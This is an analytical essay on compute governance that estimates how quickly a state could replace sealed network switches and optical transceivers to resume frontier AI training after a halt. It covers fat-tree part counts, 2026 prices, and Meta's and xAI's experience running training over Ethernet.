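# Replacing withheld optical transceivers and network switches from commercial supply

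## Sealing up the network so that AI chips cannot train together

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, are trained on very large numbers of chips working on a single calculation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions clusters of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Chips built to train and run AI models are called accelerators. One accelerator cannot hold a frontier model, let alone work through its training data in a reasonable time, so the chips share the work and constantly pass intermediate results to one another over a network of switches, optical modules and fibres.

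States that agreed to halt frontier training could use this dependence. They could leave the accelerators in their data centres, remove the networking equipment and store it under seal elsewhere, an arrangement called separation below. The accelerators would remain useful for smaller jobs, especially inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Like storing nuclear warheads apart from their missiles, separation keeps both parts intact, but the owner needs time to put them back together. The length of this delay is uncertain, because switches and optical modules are commercial goods, and a state that wanted to train again might not need the sealed ones.

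### The parts of a cluster network

Accelerators sit in servers, which sit in racks. Within a server or rack, a scale-up network joins the accelerators through very fast links, which are often proprietary and often run over copper. Nvidia's version is NVLink. A scale-out network of switches, transceivers and fibres connects the servers or racks into one cluster. In an overview of Amazon's Trainium2 chip, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second for each H100, compared with 50 for the scale-out network. Clusters need both networks, and developers split individual matrix multiplications across the fast links and leave less frequent exchanges to the slower ones.

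When an accelerator sends data to another at the far end of the hall, the data go first to a network card in the server and then to a transceiver, a small plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light for a fibre and back. A second transceiver at the other end of the fibre restores the electrical signal and passes it to a switch, a box built around one or more switch chips that reads each packet's destination and forwards the packet through the right port. A packet may cross several switches, and each stretch of fibre needs a pair of transceivers. Over a few metres, a copper cable can replace the fibre and both its transceivers. Labels such as 400G, 800G and 1.6T give a transceiver's speed in gigabits or terabits per second. A byte has eight bits, so a 400G link carries 50 gigabytes per second.

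A switch has a limited number of ports, so a bigger cluster needs more layers of switches. According to a SemiAnalysis article on clusters of 100,000 H100s, one or two layers are enough to connect every chip in a small cluster to every other at 400G, but the cost of the optics rises steeply in large clusters. Designers save money by using copper or short-range transceivers within a building. Longer-range transceivers join these "islands" at lower bandwidth.

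Without its scale-out network, a cluster splits into pods, groups of accelerators with fast links among themselves and slower links, or none, to the rest. An H100 working at half its peak 8-bit speed performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 100,000 of them need about twelve days for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a former US executive order required developers to report a run. A pod of 128 would need about 25 years. Joining many pods over ordinary internet connections has so far been a poor substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

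However, the pods are getting larger. TrendForce's *Beyond the Chip* describes scale-up links that connect accelerators across racks so that they work as a single system. As pods grow, removing the scale-out network leaves more training capacity intact, and at some point an agreement would have to cover part of the scale-up network too.

### Halts and breakout time

The most detailed draft of a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for stopping work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Under another plan, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries would pause AI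 development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

Either way, the parties keep a lot of hardware, and each has to ask how soon the other could resume training. Breakout time is the time from a decision to leave or break an agreement until the forbidden capability exists, which is also how long everyone else has to notice and respond.

The time needed for a breakout can shrink even while all sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which installed computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke out at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it waited two years. In Gan's example, the breakout time drops below 6.89 months in month 19, after which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement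 is worth to the parties. Gan takes the inputs from a scenario rather than estimating them, so the exact dates mean little, but the rate of decline is still informative. By interpolation between these figures, a measure that added one month to the breakout time would keep the agreement worthwhile for roughly four months longer. Even a delay of weeks therefore has some value, provided the measure actually achieves it.

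### Published limits on the links between chips

In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed governing AI by limiting how chips connect, using a design they called the "fixed set". As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer would assemble accelerators into a pod in which each chip is authorised to exchange data at high speed only with the others, and could communicate only very slowly with anything outside. Security hardware would check the pod for altered firmware or added chips and disable it if it found either. A looser variant would give each chip a cryptographic identity and limit how many other chips it could connect to, and a regulator could raise or lower that limit.

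O'Gara and colleagues also list weaknesses. A few compromised devices could covertly pass averaged results from one pod to the next, so an attacker would not need to break every chip. Accelerators in large clusters also fail regularly, and a pod's fixed membership makes it awkward to swap in a spare. But the fixed set is strong against the purchase of new switches, because the limit is built into the accelerators themselves and new networking equipment would not lift it. Someone must first design and build such chips, however.

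Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the limit in the network instead of the chip, so that it could apply to accelerators already in use. Their illustrative design groups chips into pods of 128, with links that run at full speed, above 400 gigabits per second, within a pod but carry only about 1 megabit per second between pods. The design relies on training needing to send much more data between pods than inference does. When several pods train copies of one model on different data, they have to average their gradients, the corrections to each of the model's parameters, and a full set of gradients is about as large as the model. A pod doing inference receives and sends only tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, as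 their worked example.

| Use of a 128-chip pod | Traffic in one direction | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second | 16 bits per gradient, exchanged every 6.2 seconds |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes per second | A hundredth of the data, a hundredth as often |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second (1 megabit) | About a hundredth of the row above |
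| Inference | 85 kilobytes per second | 40,000 incoming tokens per second at 17 bits each |

In low-communication training, groups of accelerators exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold saving from such methods and set the limit so that training would still take around 100 times as long. They also tested the limit against a different way of dividing the work, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate values to the next pod. Even with a generous allowance for compression, 128 pods arranged this way would process about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's own training run.

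A limit this tight gets in the way of ordinary use, since loading the full Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest equipment with a physical toggle, visible to inspectors, that would open the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and random inspections would protect the cabling. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure, because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could carry enough data for distributed training. They rate the whole scheme as highly feasible within two years, and say that simply unplugging cables would also work, though perhaps not as a lasting solution.

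Later work has kept the same basic design. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* treats a rack of 72 accelerators as the pod and puts a traffic limiter on its connection to the rest of the data centre. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a follow-up from MIRI, uses simple experiments to support the claim that training and inference traffic differ, and identifies better distributed training as the main threat to that gap. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) take the threat more seriously in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They discuss low-throughput cables and physical separation between pods as quick measures that need no new chips, but they point to research at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by two orders of magnitude. They therefore recommend such limits only alongside mechanisms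 that track total computing use.

All these schemes slow the connections between pods but leave the equipment in the data centre. A few searches found no proposal to put the switches and transceivers themselves into storage. Separation therefore extends published ideas, and nobody appears to have published its details or costs.

MIRI's own draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would instead have the parties locate existing chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and give inspectors continuing physical access to check how operators use them. Outside those facilities, no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a fallback for cases where inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, which is to power the hardware off and verify that it stays off.

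Separation could not replace this kind of monitoring. By the arithmetic above, a single pod of 128 H100s would pass the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three months with no outside network. Separation would be useful in addition to monitoring, because an operator can quickly restore power to an idle data centre, whereas a data centre without switches and transceivers cannot resume frontier training until it gets some.

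### Retrieval and replacement

Scher and Thiergart note that their own scheme is easy to reverse, which applies with more force to separation. The scheme's limits rest on networking equipment, so the parties can easily relax them if large training runs become safe, but a government that changed its mind would also find the agreement "very easy" to break. Their example is the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. They add that most verification methods, including those built into chips, would struggle against years of open defiance.

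They also remark that someone would have to monitor the supply chain for interconnect equipment. They were worried about tampering, since an approved slow cable might secretly be a fast one. Under separation, the supply chain matters because a state would go there for a second network.

A state that has decided to break out can therefore reconnect its accelerators in two ways. It can retrieve the sealed equipment, with or without the other parties' permission, or replace it by buying, requisitioning or building the equivalent. The drafters of an agreement have a good deal of control over retrieval, since they can choose how far away the store is, who guards it and what happens when someone breaks a seal, but they have much less control over replacement. MIRI's draft puts export controls on AI chips, which have few uses outside AI, and on the inputs for making them. Networking equipment serves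 many other customers, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how to restrict it without disrupting activities unrelated to AI.

Withholding a network's transceivers and switches delays a state only until it recovers them or obtains substitutes, whichever is faster. If recovering the equipment from a guarded store abroad took six months but ordering working substitutes took six weeks, the delay would be six weeks, and stronger locks on the store would not lengthen it. The value of sealing up a network therefore depends on how quickly a determined government could replace the equipment.

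## What a 100,000-chip cluster would need to buy

The speed of replacement depends partly on how much must be replaced. Large clusters mostly use variants of one layout, so a few formulas are enough to estimate how many switches and transceivers a given number of accelerators needs. This section uses the example of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with one 400G connection each, about the size that several AI companies were racing to build in 2024. The estimate excludes the proprietary scale-up switches inside servers and racks, because separation would leave them in place.

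### Fat-tree arithmetic

In a simple tree network, machines plug into small switches and these plug into a switch above them, so traffic between distant machines has to share a few links at the top. A fat tree removes this bottleneck by giving every layer as much total capacity as the layer below. The design comes from Clos networks, which build a large switching system out of small switches. *Post-Quantum Cryptography in Data Centres* (2026) credits Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat with popularising it in data centres by showing that ordinary Ethernet switches were good enough. Every layer can use the same model of switch, which helps a buyer in a hurry.

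In a two-layer tree of k-port switches, each bottom-layer switch (a leaf) uses k/2 ports for endpoints, which are the servers' network connections, and k/2 for the top-layer switches (spines). Each spine has one link to every leaf, so the tree can have up to k leaves and k/2 spines. At full size, it serves k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints with 3k/2 switches. That is 3/k switches per endpoint, or 3N/k switches for N endpoints.

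A third layer connects blocks of k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches. Each block serves k²/4 endpoints and has k²/4 links to the top layer. Each top-layer switch links to k blocks, so the whole tree serves k³/4 endpoints. The k blocks contain k² switches and the top layer has k²/4, for a total of 5k²/4, or 5N/k for N endpoints. Each further layer adds 2N/k switches and N links.

With 128-port switches, two layers can connect up to 8,192 endpoints and three layers up to 524,288. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs three layers, with about 3,900 switches (5 × 100,000 / 128). These have 500,000 ports, of which 100,000 connect to the servers, 200,000 connect the bottom layer to the middle and 200,000 connect the middle to the top. Common 800G modules have two 400G ports each, so the switches need 250,000 of them. The servers need another 100,000 modules of 400G, one per accelerator.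 The total is 350,000 modules for 300,000 links.

The formulas fit clusters that companies have built. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 A100 accelerators (the generation before the H100) in two zones. Each zone is an 800-port fat tree with 40 leaf switches and 20 spine switches, which matches k²/2 and 3N/k for 40-port switches. The cluster has 122 switches, two more than the formula's 120. The paper gives 200 for the three-layer alternative, which matches 5N/k. DeepSeek needed only 1,600 ports because the eight accelerators in each server shared one connection.

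Meta's Research SuperCluster is a larger example, with a three-layer network. It has 16,000 A100s in 2,000 servers, according to Meta (2023), and an article on besthub.dev gives it 2,000 switches and 48,000 links. With 40-port switches, 5N/k and 3N give exactly those numbers of switches and links. The article's figures may therefore be calculations rather than counts, so the DeepSeek cluster is the better check on the number of switches.

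*How Many Optical Transceivers Does an NVIDIA H100 Cluster Really Need?* (2024), a page from the transceiver vendor ATOP Technology, lists 48 switches and 1,536 twin-port modules for a two-layer network of 1,024 H100s. The formulas give the same numbers for 64-port switches. For a cluster of about 100,000 chips, Patel and Nishball count 98,304 transceivers on the server side in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (2024). They also note that a four-layer design needs 1.33 times as many transceivers as a three-layer one, which is the expected ratio if each layer adds N links.

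### The same cluster with 2026 equipment

Newer accelerators have faster connections, typically 800G. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity that its ports share, so doubling the speed of each port halves the number of ports. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, examines what this means for 100,000 accelerators. A switch with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second has 64 ports at 800G, and three layers of these switches can connect at most 65,536 endpoints. Connecting all 100,000 accelerators would take a fourth layer, for a total of nearly 11,000 switches (7N/k, where N is the number of accelerators and k is the number of ports per switch).

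They get around this by dividing the network into parallel planes. Each 800G connection splits into eight 100G connections, each to a separate network with its own switches. The same switch now has 512 ports of 100G, so two layers can connect 512²/2, or 131,072, chips, which is enough for the whole cluster. One plane needs 3 × 100,000 / 512, or 586, switches, and eight planes need about 4,700. Araujo and colleagues estimate that two layers need three-fifths of the switches and two-thirds of the optics of a three-layer network with the same capacity.

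With the newest switch chips, which carry 102.4 terabits per second, four planes of 200G can connect the same cluster using about 2,340 switches. Splitting a connection does not by itself require more modules, because one 800G module can carry four separate 200G links. The example cluster would need 100,000 of these modules at the servers and 300,000 at the switches. That is more modules but fewer switches than the 400G list, and the network moves twice as much data.

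Wang, Lei and Dong (2026), in *Multi-Plane HyperX*, estimated that for a network of 65,536 cards at 1.6T each, going from three layers to eight planes of two layers would cut the number of switches from 5,120 to 3,072 and the cost per card from $10,323 to $5,075. Part of the saving comes from their assumption that eight 200G modules cost $800 while a single 1.6T module costs $1,200. They also propose dropping the second layer and wiring the switches in each plane directly to one another, which would save a further 28%. The paper only estimates costs and includes no performance measurements.

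Multi-plane fat trees, by contrast, are already used for frontier training. Araujo and colleagues report pretraining jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 accelerators over such networks. Nvidia's Ethernet design also uses multiple planes, and *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of about 128,000 endpoints for two layers.

The servers' network cards must spread packets evenly over the planes, accept them out of order at the other end, and quickly detect when a plane fails. Araujo and colleagues did this on Nvidia's ConnectX-8 and on recent cards from AMD and Broadcom, and released their protocol's specification under an open licence. H100 servers usually contain the older ConnectX-7. A state with H100s would probably have to rebuild the three-layer network or buy 100,000 new cards in addition to the equipment on the shorter list, which could be enough for a state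 with newer servers.

### Getting by with fewer parts

Both lists assume full capacity at every layer, which is more than most operators pay for. Patel and Nishball write that nobody builds a full fat tree for a large cluster, and that companies instead reduce the capacity between islands of accelerators. *Meta's H100 clusters* describes islands of 3,072 accelerators with a seventh of full capacity between them. This works because the heaviest traffic can stay inside an island and only gradients have to cross between islands. Reducing the capacity of the top layer in the 400G example in the same way would cut the number of switches from 3,900 to about 2,600.

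A state could also start reducing capacity lower in the tree, directly above the leaf switches. If each leaf has r times as much capacity towards the servers as towards the rest of the network, the three-layer tree needs (1 + 4/r) × N/k switches. The example cluster then needs 2,344 switches at half capacity (r = 2) and 1,563 at a quarter (r = 4). The leaves also have more ports free for servers, so a tree with the same number of layers can connect more of them. In a comparison in *RailX* (2025), two layers of 64-port switches connect 2,048 accelerators at full capacity and 3,072 at a third of full capacity, the latter at lower cost.

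Cutting capacity between leaves and spines to a quarter would slow training by an amount that depends on the model and on how well engineers divide the work. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide for small cloud companies, recommends half capacity for clusters of about 1,000 accelerators. A quarter across 100,000 accelerators is a more aggressive saving, but it might still suit a government that wanted a working cluster soon and could add spines later.

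Copper cables can replace some of the transceivers with no loss of capacity. A plain copper cable works up to about three metres, so a leaf switch in the same rack as its servers, or in the next rack, needs no optics to connect to them. In the 400G example, this saves all 100,000 modules at the servers and 50,000 at the switches. A third of the links are then copper, the top of the 25–33% range that Patel and Nishball give.

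The first difficulty is congestion higher in the network, because all eight accelerators in a server now send their traffic through one leaf instead of eight. Patel and Nishball's guide puts the saving at 34.8% of the training network's cost in a small cluster but says performance suffers a lot. The second difficulty is space. Meta's H100 racks hold only two servers each, so a leaf with 64 ports for accelerators would have to reach across four racks. Multi-plane networks make this worse, since one leaf in the eight-plane design serves 256 cards.

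Copper can instead connect the leaf switches to the spine switches if the leaf racks stand on either side of the spine rack. Patel and Nishball estimate that this saves 24.9% with no loss of performance, or 31.6% when combined with halving capacity. Their example has 1,024 accelerators. In a hall with thousands of switches, the switches could not all be placed within three metres of one another.

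Finally, a state could leave some network cards unconnected. Some small cloud companies already install four network cards instead of eight in a server with eight accelerators. That halves N and therefore every quantity on the list.

### Prices

Two papers from 2026 give unit prices for most of the parts, and those in *Opus* (2026) are 1.7 to 3.6 times those in the other. *Opus*, from February, uses prices for Nvidia's own products: $719 for a 400G module, $879 for 800G, $2,099 for 1.6T, and $1,041 for each 800G switch port. Wang and colleagues, writing in April, assume $200, $450 and $1,200 for the same three module speeds and $40,000 for a bare 102.4-terabit switch, or about $310 per 800G port. They say market prices may differ slightly. Much of the gap is probably Nvidia's margin, since Patel and Nishball call its transceivers highly marked up and note that buyers of Broadcom-based switches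 can use modules from any vendor.

Industry reports fit the lower set better, at least for modules. Vallo, in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*, puts 2025 revenue from optical parts for data centres at just over $18 billion and shipments of modules at 400G and above at more than 55 million. That is at most about $330 per module, if the totals are close to those round numbers. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Innolight denied rumours of 1.6T modules at $600 and said its own price for 2027 would be far higher, as Zhao Ying (2026) reports in *中际旭创电话会*. In September Goldman Sachs expected 1.6T modules to stay above $700 and 800G prices to fall by less than 10% in 2027, according to Bu Shuqing (2026) in *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈*. A buyer in the coming year therefore can't count on much cheaper optics.

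The table shows the cost of seven versions of the list at both sets of prices. The costs of the smaller switches in the 400G example are estimated by assuming that cost rises in proportion to capacity, which *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) found to fit catalogue prices well. The same paper puts the price of optical cables at 6.7 times that of copper cables, which gives a rough estimate for the copper cables.

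| Network for 100,000 accelerators | Switches | 800G modules at switches | Modules at servers | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400G, three layers, full capacity | 3,906 | 250,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 210–550 |
| Same, copper to servers | 3,906 | 200,000 | None | 170–450 |
| 400G, half capacity above the leaves | 2,344 | 150,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 130–360 |
| 400G, quarter capacity above the leaves | 1,563 | 100,000 | 100,000 (400G) | 100–260 |
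| Same, copper to servers | 1,563 | 50,000 | None | 60–170 |
| 800G, four planes, full capacity | 2,344 | 300,000 | 100,000 (800G) | 270–660 |
| 800G, four planes, half capacity above the leaves | 1,563 | 200,000 | 100,000 (800G) | 200–470 |

For comparison, Patel and Nishball put an eight-accelerator H100 server at about $270,000 in late 2024, so the example's 12,500 servers would cost around $3.4 billion. The full 400G network would cost 6–16% of that, and the thinnest version 2–5%. By a 2024 estimate, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators cost about $3 million, so 100,000 accelerators would cost about $4.2 billion, and the 800G network would add 7–16%. These shares are approximate because they combine 2024 server prices with 2026 network prices.

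Other estimates are similar. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One (2024)* puts a common networking budget at 10% of a data centre's cost. In Patel and Nishball's guide, everything in a small H100 cluster except the servers and storage adds $48,000 per server, or 18%, which covers racks and management equipment as well as the network. Innolight's managers said optical modules used to be perhaps less than 5% of cloud companies' capital spending and that the share is now rising.

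A government that owned several billion dollars' worth of idle accelerators could easily afford the equipment on any of these lists. It could pay double the market price to get ahead of other buyers and still spend less than a third of what the accelerators cost. If there is an obstacle, it is obtaining several hundred thousand modules and a few thousand switches quickly.

### Network cards, fibre and spares

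The lists contain no network cards because the cards sit inside the servers. Patel and Nishball count eight ConnectX-7 cards as part of a standard H100 server, and Meta's servers have the same arrangement. If inspectors removed only the switches and plug-in transceivers, the state would not have to replace the cards. An agreement could also require removing the cards, which would add 100,000 items to the list, but technicians would have to open 12,500 servers, and some servers do not use ordinary plug-in cards. Microsoft and OpenAI have used a single networking module per server with four twin-port sockets, which also halves the number of server-side transceivers to 49,152.

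Besides the training network, each server connects to an ordinary Ethernet network, known as the front end, for storage, management and internet access. In H100 clusters the front end typically runs at 25 to 50 gigabits per second for each accelerator, a sixteenth to an eighth of the training network's speed. Patel and Nishball report that one major firm already trains across several islands over its front end, and that Google routinely does the same between its largest groups of chips. The megabit limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed for a whole pod is tens of thousands of times lower than the front-end speed of a single accelerator. Separation would have to cover most of the front end as well, or a state could resume some training between islands before buying anything.

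Fibre is cheap but takes work to install. The 400G example has 300,000 links, and Khashab and colleagues say that connecting hundreds of thousands of fragile cables is perhaps the hardest part of bringing a cluster into service. Construction dust gets into connectors, and a noticeable share of the cables don't work properly at first. Multi-plane networks split each connection several ways, and Nvidia's version uses passive boxes that sort the fibres so technicians have fewer cables to run. A state that still had its old fibre in place would avoid much of this work, but its new modules would have to match the type of fibre. Short-range modules reach about 50 metres. Modules that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres cost up to 2.5 times as much, according to Patel and Nishball. If the whole top layer of the 400G network needed them, the cost would rise by up to $130 million at Nvidia's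 prices.

The buyer also needs spares. Patel and Nishball calculate that if a link between a server and a leaf fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 such links has its first failure after about 26 minutes. At that rate, a 100-day training run would have about 5,500 failures on these links alone. Many links recover without a new part, and Araujo and colleagues' protocol lets a job continue through most failures, so several thousand spare modules would probably be enough. Operators already keep spare parts on site, and inspectors would have to seal these too, or the state would start with some of the parts it needs.

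## Standard Ethernet switches: the clusters of Meta and xAI

The parts lists above treat switches as interchangeable apart from their number of ports, but in 2023 most builders of AI clusters used InfiniBand, a specialised network whose switches come almost entirely from Nvidia. InfiniBand had over 80% of the market late that year, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). If frontier training depended on InfiniBand, a state whose switches were under seal would have to buy replacements from a single American company, whereas it could choose from many suppliers if ordinary Ethernet switches are good enough. Meta and xAI have both trained large models over Ethernet, and their accounts and those of their suppliers give some idea of how much performance is lost and how much extra setup time is needed.

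### Why training is hard on an ordinary network

When two ordinary servers exchange data, their processors handle every packet. That is too slow for accelerators, so AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the processors. InfiniBand has always supported RDMA, and RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) adds it to Ethernet. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao et al., 2024) explains that the network card wraps each RDMA message in a regular Ethernet packet. Switches can forward these packets like any others, and training software uses the same commands on InfiniBand and RoCE.

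An InfiniBand switch sends a packet only after the next device has signalled that it has room, so packets rarely get lost, whereas an Ethernet switch sends without waiting and drops packets when its memory fills up. Standard RoCE handles losses badly because the sending card resends the missing packet and everything it sent after it. Operators therefore usually turn on a feature that lets a nearly full switch pause its neighbours. But a pause also delays packets bound for uncongested parts of the network, and pauses can spread back to the senders.

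Training makes congestion worse. Thousands of accelerators finish a calculation at nearly the same moment, send at full speed and cannot continue until the slowest transfer arrives. Ethernet switches normally choose among parallel paths by applying a formula to the addresses in a packet. This keeps each stream on one path and spreads different streams more or less at random. The load evens out when there are many small streams, but training produces a few very large ones. When two of them land on the same link, each gets half the speed while other links sit idle. In a simulation by Gangidi and colleagues with 1,000 equal streams on 16 links, the busiest link carried over 1.2 times the average load. Real jobs had fewer streams and a worse imbalance.

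Better routing does not help when many machines send to one receiver at once, because they all share the last link to it. The queue in the switch in front of the receiver grows until the senders slow down.

### Meta's paired clusters

In March 2024, Meta (2024) described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one on RoCE and one on InfiniBand, with a 400G connection for every accelerator. The company had been unable to choose between the two network types. Three months later, Meta (2024) explained that it had run RoCE clusters for four years, but none with more than about 4,000 accelerators. Its InfiniBand clusters had reached 16,000 but were poorly integrated with the rest of its systems. It designed the RoCE cluster to be built quickly and the InfiniBand cluster to have full capacity at every layer.

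The InfiniBand cluster used Nvidia's Quantum-2 switches. The RoCE cluster used Wedge400 and Minipack2 rack switches, whose designs are public through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group for sharing hardware designs. The layer above used Arista 7800 switches, large modular machines with enough packet memory to absorb sudden bursts. A state that bought only small switches with little memory would therefore have less room for error.

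In a test of collective communication, where many accelerators exchange data together, Meta's small clusters used more than 90% of the available bandwidth without any adjustment, while its large clusters initially used between 10% and 90%. The large clusters also exceeded 90% after Meta changed how its scheduler placed jobs, how the network routed traffic and how Nvidia's communication library behaved. Meta does not attribute the low initial results to either network in particular. It trained Llama 3 on both clusters, reported equivalent performance after tuning, and used the RoCE cluster for the largest model.

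This is close to a controlled comparison, because the company, accelerators and cluster size were the same on both sides. Meta did not publish the measurements behind the word "equivalent", but its paper by Gangidi and colleagues describes in detail the work that RoCE required.

On an earlier generation of clusters, Meta gave each stream a fixed path according to its destination. This worked when one job filled whole racks, but when jobs filled only part of a rack, it slowed training by more than 30% in some cases. As a stopgap, Meta doubled the capacity between the leaf and spine switches. Doing the same in the 400G example of 100,000 accelerators would add about 1,560 switches and 100,000 transceivers, so an operator that lacks the skill to tune its network can end up needing more hardware. Meta later cut the extra capacity from 100% to 12.5% by using a central controller that recalculated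 the routes about every 30 seconds.

Meta found the controller too complicated for its largest clusters. It instead split each transfer into several streams and configured the switches to use one more packet field when choosing a path, which improved one benchmark by up to 40%. It also stopped using DCQCN, the usual method for slowing down RoCE senders during congestion, after extensive tuning helped little and new firmware introduced bugs. The communication library instead made each sender wait for the receiver's permission, and after more than a year Meta reported stable performance. In many cases, tuning the library and the network together more than doubled performance compared with the default settings.

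Most of these fixes are changes to settings and software rather than equipment, and Meta has described them publicly. A state that ran Ethernet before a halt would still have its configuration files and the people who wrote them. A state that used InfiniBand would have to redo much of the tuning, but it might not need new network cards, because many ConnectX-7 cards in H100 servers can run either protocol.

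Mixing equipment causes additional faults. One new Meta cluster was slower than expected, and engineers eventually found that its spine switches ran a different version of the vendor's software, which delayed packets inside the switch. In another cluster, a few switches dropped packets because their software used the wrong size for an internal memory. This fault appeared only when a firmware upgrade was combined with a bursty job and faster accelerators. A government that combined whatever switches it could get from several makers should expect more problems of this kind.

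### Colossus and the time needed for installation

xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, showed that Ethernet could work at 100,000 accelerators. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the network, says that the two companies built the facility and the computer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor. It does not say how many accelerators took part in that first training. Khashab and colleagues, writing for Nvidia in 2026, give four months for reaching full capacity and compare this with the one to two years over which a conventional cloud data centre fills up.

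A state leaving an agreement would have less to do because its building, power, cooling and servers, and perhaps its fibre, would already be in place. The 122 days therefore overstate the time it would need on site. The 19 days are a better guide, but only if the parts have arrived and the network's manufacturer is helping. The manual work is modest. At one transceiver per minute, plugging in the 350,000 transceivers in the 400G example would take about 5,800 hours, or a little over a week for 100 technicians working eight-hour days. Mounting the switches, running any missing fibre and tracking down bad links would take additional time.

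Colossus is weaker evidence about ordinary Ethernet because its network is Spectrum-X, which combines Nvidia's own Ethernet switches and network cards. The switches choose a path for each packet instead of for whole streams, and the cards can handle packets that arrive out of order. According to Nvidia, Colossus maintained 95% data throughput, while standard Ethernet would achieve only 60% at this scale because of thousands of collisions. But Nvidia was selling Spectrum-X, and Meta's results are hard to reconcile with such a large gap. Meta has since gone from 24,000 to 129,000 accelerators in one RoCE cluster.

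### Faulty links and the first full training job

Khashab and colleagues call the period from installing the accelerators to running a full-scale training job "Time-to-AI". The dusty connectors and faulty cables mentioned above lengthen it. Operators disable bad links to avoid slowing the rest of the network, but the disabled links are unevenly distributed, so some pairs of leaf switches lose much more capacity than others.

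The researchers disabled 10% of the links between leaf and spine switches in a 60-server test network with Spectrum-X. Bandwidth for the slowest pairs of accelerators fell by 11%, and the longest delays grew by 7%. In a separate test of collective communication, Spectrum-X stayed within 3–10% of the best possible result as links were lost, while the performance of traditional Ethernet fell by a larger proportion than the number of links. A state with Spectrum-X or something similar could therefore start training while technicians were still cleaning connectors. With older switches, it would have to repair more links first or accept slower training in the beginning.

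They also compared Spectrum-X with standard RoCE when all the links were working.

| Test by Khashab and colleagues | Standard RoCE | Spectrum-X |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between pairs under full load (64 servers) | Median of 300 gigabits per second, 25 for some pairs | At least 377 for 99% of pairs |
| All-to-all exchange, alone | 43 gigabytes per second | 49.3 |
| All-to-all exchange beside another one | Less than 11 gigabytes per second | Almost no loss |
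| DeepSeek-V3 training step, alone (16 servers) | 735 milliseconds | 667 milliseconds |
| DeepSeek-V3 training step with background traffic | 1,180 milliseconds | 668 milliseconds |

The worst figures for RoCE come from jobs that compete for the same network. A state that broke out to train one model could give it the whole cluster, so the 10% longer training step is a better guide to that case. The figure could be higher at 100,000 accelerators, where one job runs many exchanges at once and these can interfere with each other. But the RoCE network in these tests used DCQCN and the ordinary path formula. By 2024 Meta had abandoned DCQCN and modified the formula, so an experienced operator would probably do better than the middle column suggests. Khashab and colleagues write that careful engineering has made RoCE good enough for current clusters, and that its limits show at hundreds of thousands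 of accelerators.

The type of network also affects what happens to a job when a link fails later. In a network with a single plane, losing the link to a server's network card crashed the connection. With four planes, traffic moved to the other three within 3 milliseconds. A software method took 1.08 seconds to do the same.

### Ethernet in 2026

Large builders have mostly moved to Ethernet since Meta's experiment. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) reports that Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of sales of data centre switches for AI clusters by 2025. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among the buyers. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra accelerators, but Ethernet kept about two-thirds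 of the market, according to Digital IT News' *Dell'Oro Group Report*.

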